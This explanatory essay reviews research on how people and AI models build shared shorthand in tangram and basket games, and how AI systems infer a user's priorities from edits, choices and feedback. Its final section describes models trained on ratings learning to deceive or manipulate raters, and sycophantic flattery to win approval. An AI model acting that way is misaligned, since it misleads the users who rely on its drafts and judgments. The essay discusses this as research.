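When a seriously ill patient can't speak for themselves, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. This is a much harder version of the assistant's problem. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and the people who would decide for them tried to predict their answers. The predictions were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the person who would decide, or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

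The assistant has one important advantage over the relatives. A wife may know her husband's tastes in food and films very well but never have seen him choose whether to go on a ventilator. The assistant has written about twenty letters and seen what the head changed in them. This suggests he should trust his knowledge of the head where she has corrected him, and be much less sure about decisions that have never come up.

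Long agreement can make this hard to see. Suppose the assistant thinks the letter must always fit on one page, while the head's rule is one page unless the charity loses a major funder. The charity hasn't lost one in twenty quarters, so both rules predict every letter so far equally well. By Bayes' theorem, the letters give him no reason to favour either rule, yet he and the head have both probably become more confident each time they agreed.

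Something similar happened at Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer of welding equipment. For decades, its workers in Cleveland received large bonuses that depended partly on managers' judgment, and both sides considered them fair. Then the company expanded abroad and lost so much money there that it made an overall loss, even though profits in Cleveland reached a record. Until then, nobody had needed to decide whether a fair bonus depended on Cleveland's profits or the whole company's. Lincoln chose Cleveland's and had to borrow money to pay the bonuses.

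A partnership can also stop learning too early. Gibbons and Henderson describe a model by Sylvain Chassang in which an employer doesn't know which of a worker's methods are any good. Even good methods sometimes fail, so while she is still learning about them she has to penalise some honest failures. Once the pair have found a few methods that work, finding more may not justify penalising more honest failures. Two pairs who start out alike can therefore settle permanently on different methods, some better than others. After twenty letters, the assistant may know exactly what kind of letter the head will approve without either of them knowing whether she would have preferred another kind.

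Gibbons and Henderson suggest that good managers may look for situations that test the limits of an agreement, or even create them. The head could ask her assistant what he would write if the charity lost its largest funder. If he answers "one page, as always", she will learn that they have been following different rules. Talking in advance has limits, though, as the studies of patients show. Gibbons and Henderson also cite a model in which people can't discuss some situations until they have experienced them together.

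## Whether people and AI models develop shared shorthand

An AI model could also write twenty letters for the head of the charity, and software could put the letters and all her comments on them in its context window. The model would then have a record of much the same history as the assistant has. To test whether models use such a record as people do, researchers have had them play the tangram game, in which human pairs soon shorten long descriptions to names like "the ice skater".

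In 2024, Hua and Artzi found that models could often follow a partner's increasingly short descriptions but didn't shorten their own. Much more capable models tested since then still rarely shorten their descriptions much unless someone instructs or trains them to.

### GPT-5 in the tangram game

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, paired people with each other, people with OpenAI's GPT-5, and GPT-5 with a copy of itself. Each pair played 50 rounds with the same ten figures, so each figure came up five times. The partners took turns as director and matcher. After every round, both saw which figure the matcher had picked and which was right. GPT-5 got the same instructions as the people, plus notes on how to format its answers.

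The first experiment kept data from 109 participants, who did not know whether their partner was a person.

| Pair | Accuracy, first ten rounds | Accuracy, last ten rounds | Words per description, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 to 6 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | still about 30 at the end |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 to 56 |

The copies of GPT-5 ended up more accurate than the people. They also settled on stable descriptions. By the end, the share of words they repeated from one description of a figure to the next was about twice that of human pairs. But their descriptions were still 56 words long. A delegate who worked this way would summarise an old letter every time he mentioned it, instead of calling it "the youth club one".

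The mixed pairs also improved, but they finished below where the human pairs had started. People often proposed short names that GPT-5 didn't adopt.

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to compare the figures to familiar things, keep its descriptions very short, and shorten them further as the game went on. For example, a description might start as "leaping dancer" plus a list of details and end as just "leaping dancer". With this prompt, messages in mixed pairs were about as short as those between people. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the original prompt but still clearly below that of human pairs, and partners in mixed pairs still reused fewer words than human pairs did.

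The prompt did make GPT-5 more convincing. In the second experiment, 59% of its partners thought it was human, compared with 12% under the original prompt. The new prompt made it sound like someone who shared a shorthand with them. This is a risk because a delegator who believes that she and her delegate understand each other will leave more out.

### The same words with a stranger

The stable descriptions in the AI pairs look like something the two copies agreed on, but they could also be what any copy of GPT-5 would say about that figure. Similarly, two fundraisers who have never met will both write "grant" and "outcomes" without having developed a private language.

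Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, separated these possibilities by creating invented pairs, which they call pseudo-dyads. They combined a round from one real pair with a round from another. Both rounds had the same target, came from a similar point in the game and, as far as possible, had the same number of turns and the same outcome. Both speakers in an invented pair had therefore described the figure before, but never to each other. If real partners' words match because of their shared history, the match should mostly disappear in the invented pairs.

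People did develop shared shorthand. In recordings of 42 human pairs, roughly one turn in five contained wording that the two partners shared. The odds of such a turn were almost seven times as high in real pairs as in invented ones. The 21 invented human pairs had only 14 shared expressions in total.

With GPT-5, shared history made no detectable difference. On average, 97.9% of turns in the real AI pairs contained shared wording, compared with 98.2% in the invented pairs, which matched copies that had not talked to each other.

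This is good evidence that matching words alone don't show that two models have built common ground, but weaker evidence that the models learned nothing from each other. GPT-5 used about eight times as many words per turn as the people did, and two long descriptions of the same lime-green crown will nearly always share some words. Overlap was already at 98%, so a shared history could hardly raise it. A second measure, which tracked how much shared wording each pair produced over the game, showed a modest gap between real and invented AI pairs in the middle rounds.

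The AI pairs in Jones and colleagues' experiment also improved, from 56% to 99%, but they may have learned more about the figures than about each other. After ten rounds of feedback, each copy could identify the details that distinguished the figures, which would help it with any partner.

### Three explanations for the mixed pairs

The models' long messages are the easiest part to explain. Typing takes people effort, but a model has no such reason to be brief, so its weight on saving effort in the formula for choosing an utterance is close to zero. This can't be the main reason mixed pairs choose the wrong figure, because their accuracy still lagged after the second prompt had fixed the length.

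GPT-5 may also have ignored whether its last description had worked, though this doesn't seem to fully explain why the mixed pairs lagged. People tend to reuse a description after their partner picks the right figure. Jones and colleagues found this tendency in every combination of director and matcher except GPT-5 describing figures to a person. Ignoring success would be a serious fault in a delegate, who would be as likely to rewrite the paragraph the head praised as the one she crossed out. But under the second prompt, GPT-5 did reuse successful descriptions more, and the mixed pairs still lagged.

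The remaining explanation is that people and models interpret the figures differently. When two people played, 68% of descriptions compared the figure to something familiar, such as an ice skater. When two copies of GPT-5 played, only 5% of descriptions did, and the rest mostly listed triangles and diamonds or mixed the two styles. Two copies of one model share any biases from training, which would explain why they do so well together.

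*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in larger groups. People and copies of an open Chinese model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, met in random pairs for 40 rounds and described a single tangram. After each round, they saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. When one member in eight was an AI, the group agreed slightly more than an all-human group, and about 80% of its final expressions were comparisons to real things ("rabbit"). When three in four were AIs, the group agreed about as well but used the models' terms ("triangle", "asymmetrical"), and 5% of its final expressions were comparisons. Agreement was weakest between these proportions, falling 23% below the all-human level when there was one AI for every two people.

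Nobody in these groups had to pick out a figure, so a vague description had no consequences for them. Still, the results fit the idea that the two kinds of speaker start out describing things differently and that one has to adapt to the other.

Telling GPT-5 to use comparisons didn't close the gap, so the difference probably involves more than style. A model can call a figure a "leaping dancer" when its partner sees a man falling over.

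The main evidence for this explanation is that the other two failed. People may also have added to the problem, because they wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other, which gave short names less chance to catch on.

### Newer models and blunter instructions

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off so that it would reply quickly. In each of four rounds, a director had to get a matcher to put 12 photographs of baskets in order, and the two could talk as much as they liked. Human pairs improved from 80% accuracy to over 90%. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points a round, partly because the model began to describe baskets in the wrong order. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in any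 other kind of pair and did not improve.

The accuracy of two copies of GPT-5.2 also fell, from 92% to 77%, whereas copies of GPT-5 had reached 99% with the tangrams. Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) investigated this conflict in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, with an experiment that included GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-5.5. The context window kept the pictures and results from earlier rounds, which the first basket study had not shown again. Both models had high accuracy under every prompt. Some of the earlier decline therefore probably happened because the model could not look back at those pictures and results, which matters for anyone who wants a model to learn from old letters.

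The length of the models' descriptions depended on the prompt. One version asked the models to be informative but concise, in the spirit of Grice's maxims, but GPT-5.5 still used about 710 words a round and GPT-5.2 about 1,250. The other version told them to track their earlier descriptions and keep shortening them. With this prompt, GPT-5.5's wording fell by three-quarters, and by the fifth round it named 12 baskets in about 33 words ("rect picnic", "bunny red eye") with 97.5% accuracy.

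So GPT-5.5 could use shorthand but didn't infer from the situation that it should. The two prompts also differed in other ways, such as the output format, so the instruction to shorten may not explain the whole effect. GPT-5.5 also played only with copies of itself. Another copy will understand a name coined in the first round, but a person may take it to mean a different basket. Human directors avoid this problem by shortening a description only after the matcher has accepted it.

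Other companies' models have had less testing. Bingham (2026) reports in *TRACE* that an earlier study by Zhao and Conwell tried five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the tangrams, none newer than GPT-5-mini, and that AI pairs formed nothing like the human conventions. In the basket study, GPT-5.2 played a few games with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. These pairs did worse than two copies of GPT-5.2, as one would expect if copies benefit from thinking alike, but one or two games per pairing are too few to show much. The results for mixed pairs come from GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and the newer models released since then may do better with people.

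### Training a model to shorten

If models are wordy because nothing penalizes length, training can add a penalty. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, did this with Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google. They had one copy describe pictures to another in simulated games with four pictures each. At every turn the speaker produced four descriptions, and the listener guessed from each separately. Training then taught the speaker to prefer the shortest description that had worked over any that were longer or had failed.

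Suppose the four descriptions have 12, 9, 6 and 3 words, and the listener gets all but the shortest right. The six-word description then ranks above the other three. The rule doesn't compare a description with the one from the previous round. Descriptions get shorter over a game because the listener can see the earlier exchanges, so three words that fail early on, when the listener needs more detail, are enough later.

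When the trained model then described photographs to people, its messages became 41% shorter over a game, while the listeners' success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also responded faster to this model than to versions that didn't adapt. Both parts of the reward were necessary. A model trained only on success got slightly wordier during the game, and when a model was trained only on brevity, a simulated listener's accuracy was close to chance.

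These results show that a model can develop shorthand that people understand, despite any doubts raised by the mixed pairs. However, the tangram model had extra training first. The original Gemma couldn't describe the figures distinctly, so Vaduguru and colleagues used descriptions written by people to adjust the part that processes images. This may have helped the model by teaching it to see the figures more as people do. The model was also always the speaker, so it never had to adopt a name that a person proposed.

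In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) trained two small open models on human conversation instead. They searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters mention at length and later refer to more briefly. Training rewarded the models for using the brief version on a repeat mention but not on the first, when the listener could not yet know what it meant. In a word-guessing game with another model as listener, the trained Gemma shortened its messages by 26% and the trained Llama by 14%. Gemma's messages fell to 31 characters, compared with about 17 for people who played consistently.

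Training can also reward the model for how easily a listener finds the object, not just for whether they find it. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) does this by simulating where people look as they search, and reports much more efficient descriptions than training on the outcome alone.

All these models learn a general habit of saying less about things that have come up before, rather than a shorthand with any particular user. Vaduguru and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for brevity might recommend a product in a few persuasive words by leaving out something important. A model summarising a bad quarter for the head could save words in the same way.

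### How far a naming game bears on the letter

In delegation, the AI model is mostly the matcher, since the person delegating gives brief instructions and the model has to understand them. The model's own wordiness is only a nuisance, because its replies take longer to read. Studies in which a person directs and a model matches are more relevant, and their results are mixed. Models have done about as well as people at picking out ordinary photographs from short descriptions, but GPT-5.2 did poorly when people described baskets to it.

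A model that perfectly matched phrases to what they refer to would know which letter "last time" means, but not what the head wants copied from it. A model could also learn from her edits that she always wants one page, even if they never coined a phrase together. So a model's performance at the naming game doesn't show whether it has learned or can learn her priorities.

People have begun to write to AI models in fewer words. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) compared 1,000 requests that non-professional users sent to ChatGPT in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, and found the later ones more fragmentary and less explicit, probably because users have come to rely on the system to guess the task. Giving such brief requests to a system that doesn't know them saves users effort only when they want what most people want.

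*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) uses a task closer to delegated work. A "helper" sees a pattern of four tiles and tells a "worker" how to build it from a set of 24. The same four tiles appear in a new arrangement in each of four puzzles, so a pair that remembers the tiles should get faster and more accurate. In half of the sessions, the helper can also see the worker's progress.

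Forty people did the task with GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025, in one role or the other. Pairs solved more puzzles when the helper could see the work, as human pairs do. But accuracy did not improve from one puzzle to the next in either condition, and the partners had few expressions in common, and fewer over time. Any shorthand that developed usually came from the model, which referred to tiles by internal numbers such as "ID 10". Some people adopted these numbers but then had to remember which tile was which or ask for a list.

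In one exchange, a person told GPT-4.1 to place a cream tile with horizontal lines, and then to rotate it by 90 degrees. When the person asked for the same tile in the next puzzle, GPT-4.1 placed it unrotated, and the person had to repeat the correction. Poelitz and colleagues describe this as the model forgetting an earlier correction. But the earlier messages don't make clear whether the person wanted that tile rotated every time or only in the first pattern, and a human worker might also have been unsure. When the head moves the bad news to the first paragraph, her delegate likewise has to decide whether she wants it there every time or only in that document.

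## How AI systems learn a user's priorities from choices, edits and feedback

Suppose an AI model drafts the quarterly letter, and the head moves the news of a lost grant from the last paragraph to the first. A good delegate would learn from that edit. This requires preference inference, which means estimating what someone wants from what they say, choose, correct or leave alone.

The standard method treats the edit as a choice, since she could have left the paragraph where it was. Let θ stand for her priorities, which the system can't see, and let U(a; θ) measure how good option *a* is for someone with those priorities. The system assumes that she picks option *a* with probability

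P(a | θ) = exp(β · U(a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · U(a′; θ))

where the sum covers every option a′ that she had. The number β measures how reliably she picks what is best for her. If β is zero, she picks at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the best option. In between, she makes mistakes, but fewer costly ones than trivial ones. Bayes' rule then updates the system's belief about her priorities, just as it updated the assistant's belief about the letter when he heard the instruction.

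Suppose the head wants either candour or reassurance from the letter, and the system starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. If she wants candour, there is a 0.8 chance that she would make this edit, and if she wants reassurance, the chance is 0.1. (With β = 1, a head who wants candour values moving the paragraph about 1.4 points more than leaving it where it is, and one who wants reassurance values moving it about 2.2 points less.) The products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for candour and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for reassurance, so after the edit the probability of candour is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or 0.89. If she makes the same edit next quarter, that probability rises to 0.98.

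The second edit counts in full only if it is independent of the first. If she made both edits because one trustee kept complaining about buried news, they reveal less about her own priorities than the calculation implies.

### One funder or all of them

Suppose the charity sends each funder its own version of the letter, and both edits were to letters for the same foundation. She may want candour with everyone, or only with this foundation, whose director hates surprises. The table gives each possibility half of the initial 0.5 for candour.

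| What the head wants | At the start | After two edits for this foundation | After one more edit, for another funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour with every funder | 25% | 49% | 89% |
| Candour with this foundation only | 25% | 49% | 11% |
| Reassurance with every funder | 50% | 2% | under 1% |

After two edits, the system can predict with near certainty what she wants for this foundation, but it has no basis for predicting what she wants for the others. A hundred more edits to this foundation's letters would not help, because both kinds of candour would lead to the same edits, but one edit to another funder's letter would help a lot.

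The system also can't learn a rule that isn't among the ones it considers. Perhaps the head wants the most important item first, and for two quarters that item happened to be bad news. No row in the table describes this rule, so the system will become confident in a wrong one.

### Turning behaviour into choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that the same formula covers many kinds of behaviour besides edits. To use it, the system needs to know what else the person could have done, and what each of those options would have meant for its own actions. When someone switches a robot off, for example, the alternative was to do nothing and let it carry on. The robot can infer that the person would rather have it stand still than do whatever it was about to do. Applied to the letter, the idea looks like this:

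| What the head does | What else she could have done | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two drafts | Pick the other | The chosen draft is better |
| Moves a paragraph | Leave it, or make another edit | The new version is better than the old one |
| Writes the letter herself | Write any other letter | Few letters would be much better |
| Stops the model halfway | Let it finish | Stopping is better than what it was about to do |
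| Gives a draft a thumbs-up | Give it a thumbs-down | The draft is at least as good as she expected |

The last row is based on research that found people reward and punish a machine according to how it compares with their expectations. A user's thumbs-up for a new model's first draft may mean only that she expected something worse.

The formula also covers instructions. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by never moving, but someone who wanted that would have said so. Grice described this reasoning, and Jeon and colleagues point out that their formula for instructions is equivalent to a standard mathematical model of it.

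Even the kind of feedback the head gives is informative. If she throws a draft away and starts again, she has decided that it wasn't worth editing.

A system that learns from a user's choices usually has to guess what her options were, and it can misread her if it guesses wrong. Suppose she reads a draft on her phone, where she can easily delete a sentence but not rewrite one. A system that assumes she could have rewritten it will conclude that she wanted the sentence gone, when she only wanted it softer. Jeon and colleagues warn that a system with a wrong model of the person may infer priorities worse than those a designer could have written by hand.

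### What people leave untouched

People also reveal preferences through what they have left alone. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) returns to the robot whose instructions don't mention the vase in its path. The robot sees that people have been living in the room and the vase is still intact. For each set of priorities the owner might have, it works out how likely the room would be to end up in this state. An owner who didn't care about vases would probably have broken this one by now, so the robot walks around it.

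In another test, the robot received no instructions. It saw apple trees and a basket with two apples in it, inferred that someone wanted apples picked, and picked them. Systems that only avoid changing things can't do this, and they can also cause damage. One such system, near a toy train running around a track, immediately broke the train to stop its position from changing.

These were small simulated worlds, and the researchers gave the robot a full model of how each one worked and a list of the features that might matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced some of these hand-made parts with learned ones, and its system reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot of the robot performing it.

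At the charity, twenty old letters without an exclamation mark are similar evidence. But an intact vase is evidence only if its owner had a chance to break it. When Shah and colleagues put the vase far from the owner's usual route, the robot learned nothing about it and walked through it. Likewise, if the charity has never had a fraud, its old letters don't show how the head would report one.

An untouched sentence in a draft is even weaker evidence, because the head may not have read it carefully. A delegate that treats every untouched sentence as approved will mistake some of her oversights for preferences. For *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), Gröner and Chiou asked people to revise AI-written summaries for a particular audience. They excluded 16 people who left the first summary unchanged, which they took as a sign that these people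 weren't taking the task seriously. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) includes a simulated "weak user" who corrects only some of the things they dislike each time.

### Separating wants from mistakes

If we replace U with −U and β with −β in the choice formula, the two minus signs cancel and every probability stays the same. A head who wants candour and usually acts on that preference is therefore as likely to make any given edit as a head who wants reassurance and usually acts against that preference, so no number of edits can distinguish them.

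Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made a more general version of this argument in 2018. Any behaviour fits many combinations of what a person wants and how they fail to act on it, and they argued that favouring simple explanations doesn't rule out the absurd combinations. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, notes that many different priorities would fit what people do even if they never made mistakes.

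A head who always does the opposite of what she wants is implausible, so a system can assume that people mostly act in their own interests, which means requiring β to be positive. This assumption doesn't come from her edits, but it is safe, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave.

That deals with the absurd cases, but the formula allows only for random slips, which average out, and not for mistakes that follow a pattern. Suppose a head edits late in the evening and cuts the closing paragraph because she wants to go home. After five such evenings, the system will infer with confidence that she likes abrupt endings. Editing someone else's draft can also bias people towards what is already there. Gröner and Chiou discuss the concern that people may stop at an acceptable version, even though they would have written something quite different themselves.

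It helps an AI system to assume the right amount of error in a person's choices. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how well a robot expected a person to choose, and the robot did best when it expected good but imperfect choices. If it expected random behaviour, it had no reason to learn from anything the person did. If it expected perfect choices, many different priorities led to the same best action, so the person had no way to show which of them she had.

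Another remedy is to combine different kinds of evidence. The head's late-night cuts may mislead, but she is unlikely to make the same mistake when she compares two drafts the next morning or explains to a colleague what a good ending does. Jeon and colleagues combine such evidence by multiplying the probabilities, which works if the errors in each kind of feedback are unrelated to those in the others. She can also deliberately teach the system what she wants, in which case it should interpret her behaviour differently.

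### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their version of this idea cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and later researchers usually call it an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on priorities that only the person knows. The machine should therefore help her get what she wants rather than seek the same things for itself. If it learns that she likes coffee in the morning, for example, it should make coffee for her.

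The machine has to act before it is certain what a person wants, so it benefits from learning more about her. She benefits from teaching it, even if she has to give something up to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person who wants both paperclips and staples. She first makes two items while the machine watches. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

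Suppose a person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, and a robot watches her make two items before making more for her. If she thinks only about her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot will then conclude that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her items are worth only 1.00, but the robot learns that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items and gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

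The head might do something similar in the model's first month. She rewrites a slightly apologetic sentence that she would normally leave alone, because she expects the model to apply the lesson to every later letter. A system that assumes she is only fixing this letter might conclude that she is extremely fussy about that sentence.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of assistance games in which a single action can reveal a person's goal, provided that she chooses it to be informative and the machine interprets it on that assumption. A machine that interprets her actions as though she were working alone can do only so well in these games, because some actions look equally good for the task and differ only in what they communicate. They demonstrated this with a simple block-building task, where the meaning of an action is much easier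 to agree on than the meaning of an edit to a letter.

### Building houses without the plan

Until recently, assistance games were toy problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created one with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in an environment based on Minecraft, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help.

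The researchers first tried a popular training method that rewards the assistant for good results and lets it work out how to get them. The assistant barely helped. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place almost none.

Laidlaw and colleagues' method separates working out what the person wants from deciding what to do about it. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure then uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions. To train the assistant, they also needed a simulated person. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions and combined imitation of those recordings with planning to produce a simulated builder about as fast as a real one.

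Without an assistant, the simulated builder took an average of 245 actions to build a house. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert reduced this to 241, and the new assistant reduced it to 179. Real participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert.

The assistant could also generalise from a correction. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. One broken block is as consistent with wanting a gap in the wall as with wanting a lower wall, but the assistant had trained on many houses, and walls are usually level. Knowing which preferences tend to go together can help an assistant judge how far a correction applies. A model trained on examples of how a range of charities write to their funders has some of this knowledge, though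 it may not apply to this particular head.

Because the researchers had the plans for the houses, they could compute exactly how far each block brought a building towards its goal. Nobody can measure a letter's progress towards a candid tone that exactly. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to conversation by describing the user's goals in ordinary language. It also makes the problem more realistic by giving the assistant an imperfect model of the user.

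### Putting preferences into words

Nobody could list every θ that a person might have for a letter. With a language model, developers can have the model write down its best guess in a sentence instead. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, introduced a method called CIPHER that works this way:

1. The model finds the past documents most similar to the new one and retrieves the preferences it inferred from them.
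2. It combines these into one description and writes a draft to match.
3. The user edits the draft.
4. If she changed a lot, the model writes a new description that would explain her edits. If she changed very little, it keeps the description it used.

The method doesn't change the model's weights. Gao and colleagues tested it across 200 documents and measured its success by how much editing the user still had to do. GPT-4 simulated the user, with a different hidden preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and emojis for research papers.

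CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Giving the model the true preferences reduced editing by 86% and 94%, so CIPHER achieved about a third of the possible improvement for summaries and over three-quarters for emails.

Gao and colleagues also tried inferring a single preference for all documents. For emails, this worked better than learning nothing, but for summaries it increased editing by 20% to 35%. The model had applied preferences to documents they didn't fit. A delegate that learns "bad news first" from one foundation's letters and uses it everywhere could likewise do worse than one that learned nothing.

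Real people are harder to learn from than simulated ones. Gröner and Chiou tried two simpler methods with 30 people, who each revised ten summaries. One method gave GPT-4o the previous edits as examples, and the other kept a running list of inferred preferences. With simulated users, both methods helped after the first edit. With real people, only the running list led to a significant improvement between the first summary and the last, and just eight people used it. All eight seemed to revise mostly by cutting sentences, possibly because they were tired.

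Simulated editors also had different preferences from people. When they revised summaries for children, the results averaged 157 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 88 for people's revisions. In one note, GPT-4o correctly wrote that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but the next summaries were no shorter because the note didn't include the lengths.

Newer systems are designed to record where a preference applies. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write down each belief about a user with the evidence for it, the situations it covers, and whether it still holds. An order for oat milk might be recorded as applying to "this delivery only", so it doesn't affect later orders. On two benchmarks with changing preferences, AI agents using these records did better than agents using other memory systems. Lu and colleagues credit the better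 answers mainly to training the model to pick out what matters for the current request. They took the training examples from other models' output and checked the examples' format but not whether they were true, so a label like "all funders" could still be a guess.

*Promptile* (2026) describes a simpler approach, in which the system takes preferences from a user's past prompts and suggests them again in similar situations. If she keeps removing a preference, the system becomes less likely to suggest it in similar cases, and if she rewrites it, her version replaces the old one. The head could teach such a system to suggest candour for only one foundation by deleting the suggestion when it appears for others.

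### Learning from a few examples

The head may not be able to put their sense of tone into words. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) adjust the model's weights to fit fewer than ten examples of a person's writing instead of relying on a description.

DITTO first trains the model briefly to imitate a person's writing examples. The model then attempts the same tasks itself, and DITTO assumes the person would prefer her own text to each attempt. Ten attempts at each of four emails therefore yield 40 comparisons. Training makes the preferred texts more likely and the others less likely, and the cycle repeats with new attempts. DITTO also treats attempts from later rounds as better than those from earlier ones.

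Sixteen people, many of them doctoral students used to working with language models, each supplied four example emails. They then compared emails that different systems had written for new tasks, without knowing which system wrote which.

| System | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO, using a small open model | 68.8% |
| The same small model, trained only to imitate the examples | 55.5% |
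| GPT-4, given the examples in its instructions | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, with instructions the participant had written | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, with no personal information | 27.3% |

The participants had refined their own instructions over several attempts, but GPT-4 still did slightly worse with these than with the examples. With 16 people, that gap could be chance, but DITTO's lead over every other system was statistically significant. The results fit the earlier evidence that people can apply standards they can't put into words. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models may learn more from examples in their prompts.

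Shaikh and colleagues found that examples were also about ten times as efficient as asking people to compare pairs of drafts. An example shows the model what a good draft looks like, rather than only which of two drafts is better. But DITTO treats everything in the examples as deliberate, so if the head wrote her four letters in a hurry, it will learn to write hurried letters.

Gao and colleagues chose not to adjust a model's weights for each user, because this is expensive and could invalidate the safety testing done before release. The descriptions CIPHER writes are also easier to check than weights. The head can read a description and change it if she disagrees, but she can't tell what a model has learned about her by looking at its weights.

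### Teaching a model to update its beliefs

These methods let the language model decide how much to conclude from each piece of evidence. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that models without special training are poor at this. In their test, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds, and after each round learns which flight the user preferred. The flights differ in price, length, departure time and number of stops. The user gives each feature one of five possible weights, so there are at most 625 sets of priorities, few enough for a program to apply Bayes' rule to all of them.

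Qiu and colleagues trained models to copy that program's recommendations. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained this way agreed with the ideal program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the same model trained on the user's actual choices. Without training, the model did little better than the 33% expected by chance.

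Copying a program's guesses works better than learning from the right answers, even though the program is sometimes wrong, probably because nobody could know the right answer in the early rounds. Training a model on the right answer in those rounds rewards lucky guesses, while training it on the program's recommendation teaches it what the evidence so far supports. A delegate faces the same problem after one edit, when even the best guess about the next letter may be wrong.

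When the model trained on the program's guesses disagreed with the program, it still favored the program's second choice, giving it an average probability of 52%, compared with 17% for the program's last choice. For the model trained on actual choices, the figures were 48% and 26%. Tsvilodub and colleagues could also partly read both models' beliefs about the user from their internal activity. The model trained on actual choices had learned more about the user than it used in its recommendations.

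Both models did about as well when one of the user's five choices was random, but noticeably worse when three were. Qiu and colleagues report that the training carried over to new settings. However, a flight has four features that everyone can list, and in most of these tests the user always picks the flight she likes best. The head's priorities for a letter are harder to list, and she isn't always so consistent.

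Corrections in conversation can also train an assistant. In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026), simulated users each worked through 20 problems with an assistant and corrected it whenever it ignored one of their preferences, such as a wish for short answers. After each session, the assistant wrote notes on what it had learned, and training rewarded notes that covered all of the user's corrections without inventing any.

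Taking notes without this training reduced one small model's rate of successful solutions by 1.03%, while taking notes with it increased the rate by 3.43%. Most of the improvement came in the first few sessions. In a study with 19 real people, participants found the assistant with notes more personal, but it had trouble carrying preferences from one kind of work to another, such as from coding to writing.

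### When approval is the goal

Feedback is evidence of what a user wants, but developers also train models to earn good ratings, and people sometimes rate a response highly for the wrong reasons. Laidlaw and colleagues cite research showing that raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful answers, so training can reward a model for deceiving or manipulating them. A milder result is sycophancy, in which the model flatters users or agrees with them when it shouldn't.

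Knowing a user well could make this worse. Suppose the model has learned that the head prides herself on her frankness. It can use this to write the candid letter she wants, or to tell her that an alarming paragraph is admirably frank, which will probably get a thumbs-up. Both responses draw on the same belief about θ, so better inference doesn't prevent the flattery if the model's goal is her approval.

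*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trains an assistant to predict how a user would reply to a draft and to revise the draft before she sees it. If the assistant predicts that she would move the bad news up, it can move it first and save her the edit. But it could use the same skill to find wording that she won't question. Which of these it learns depends on whether training rewards the quality of the draft or the user's approval.

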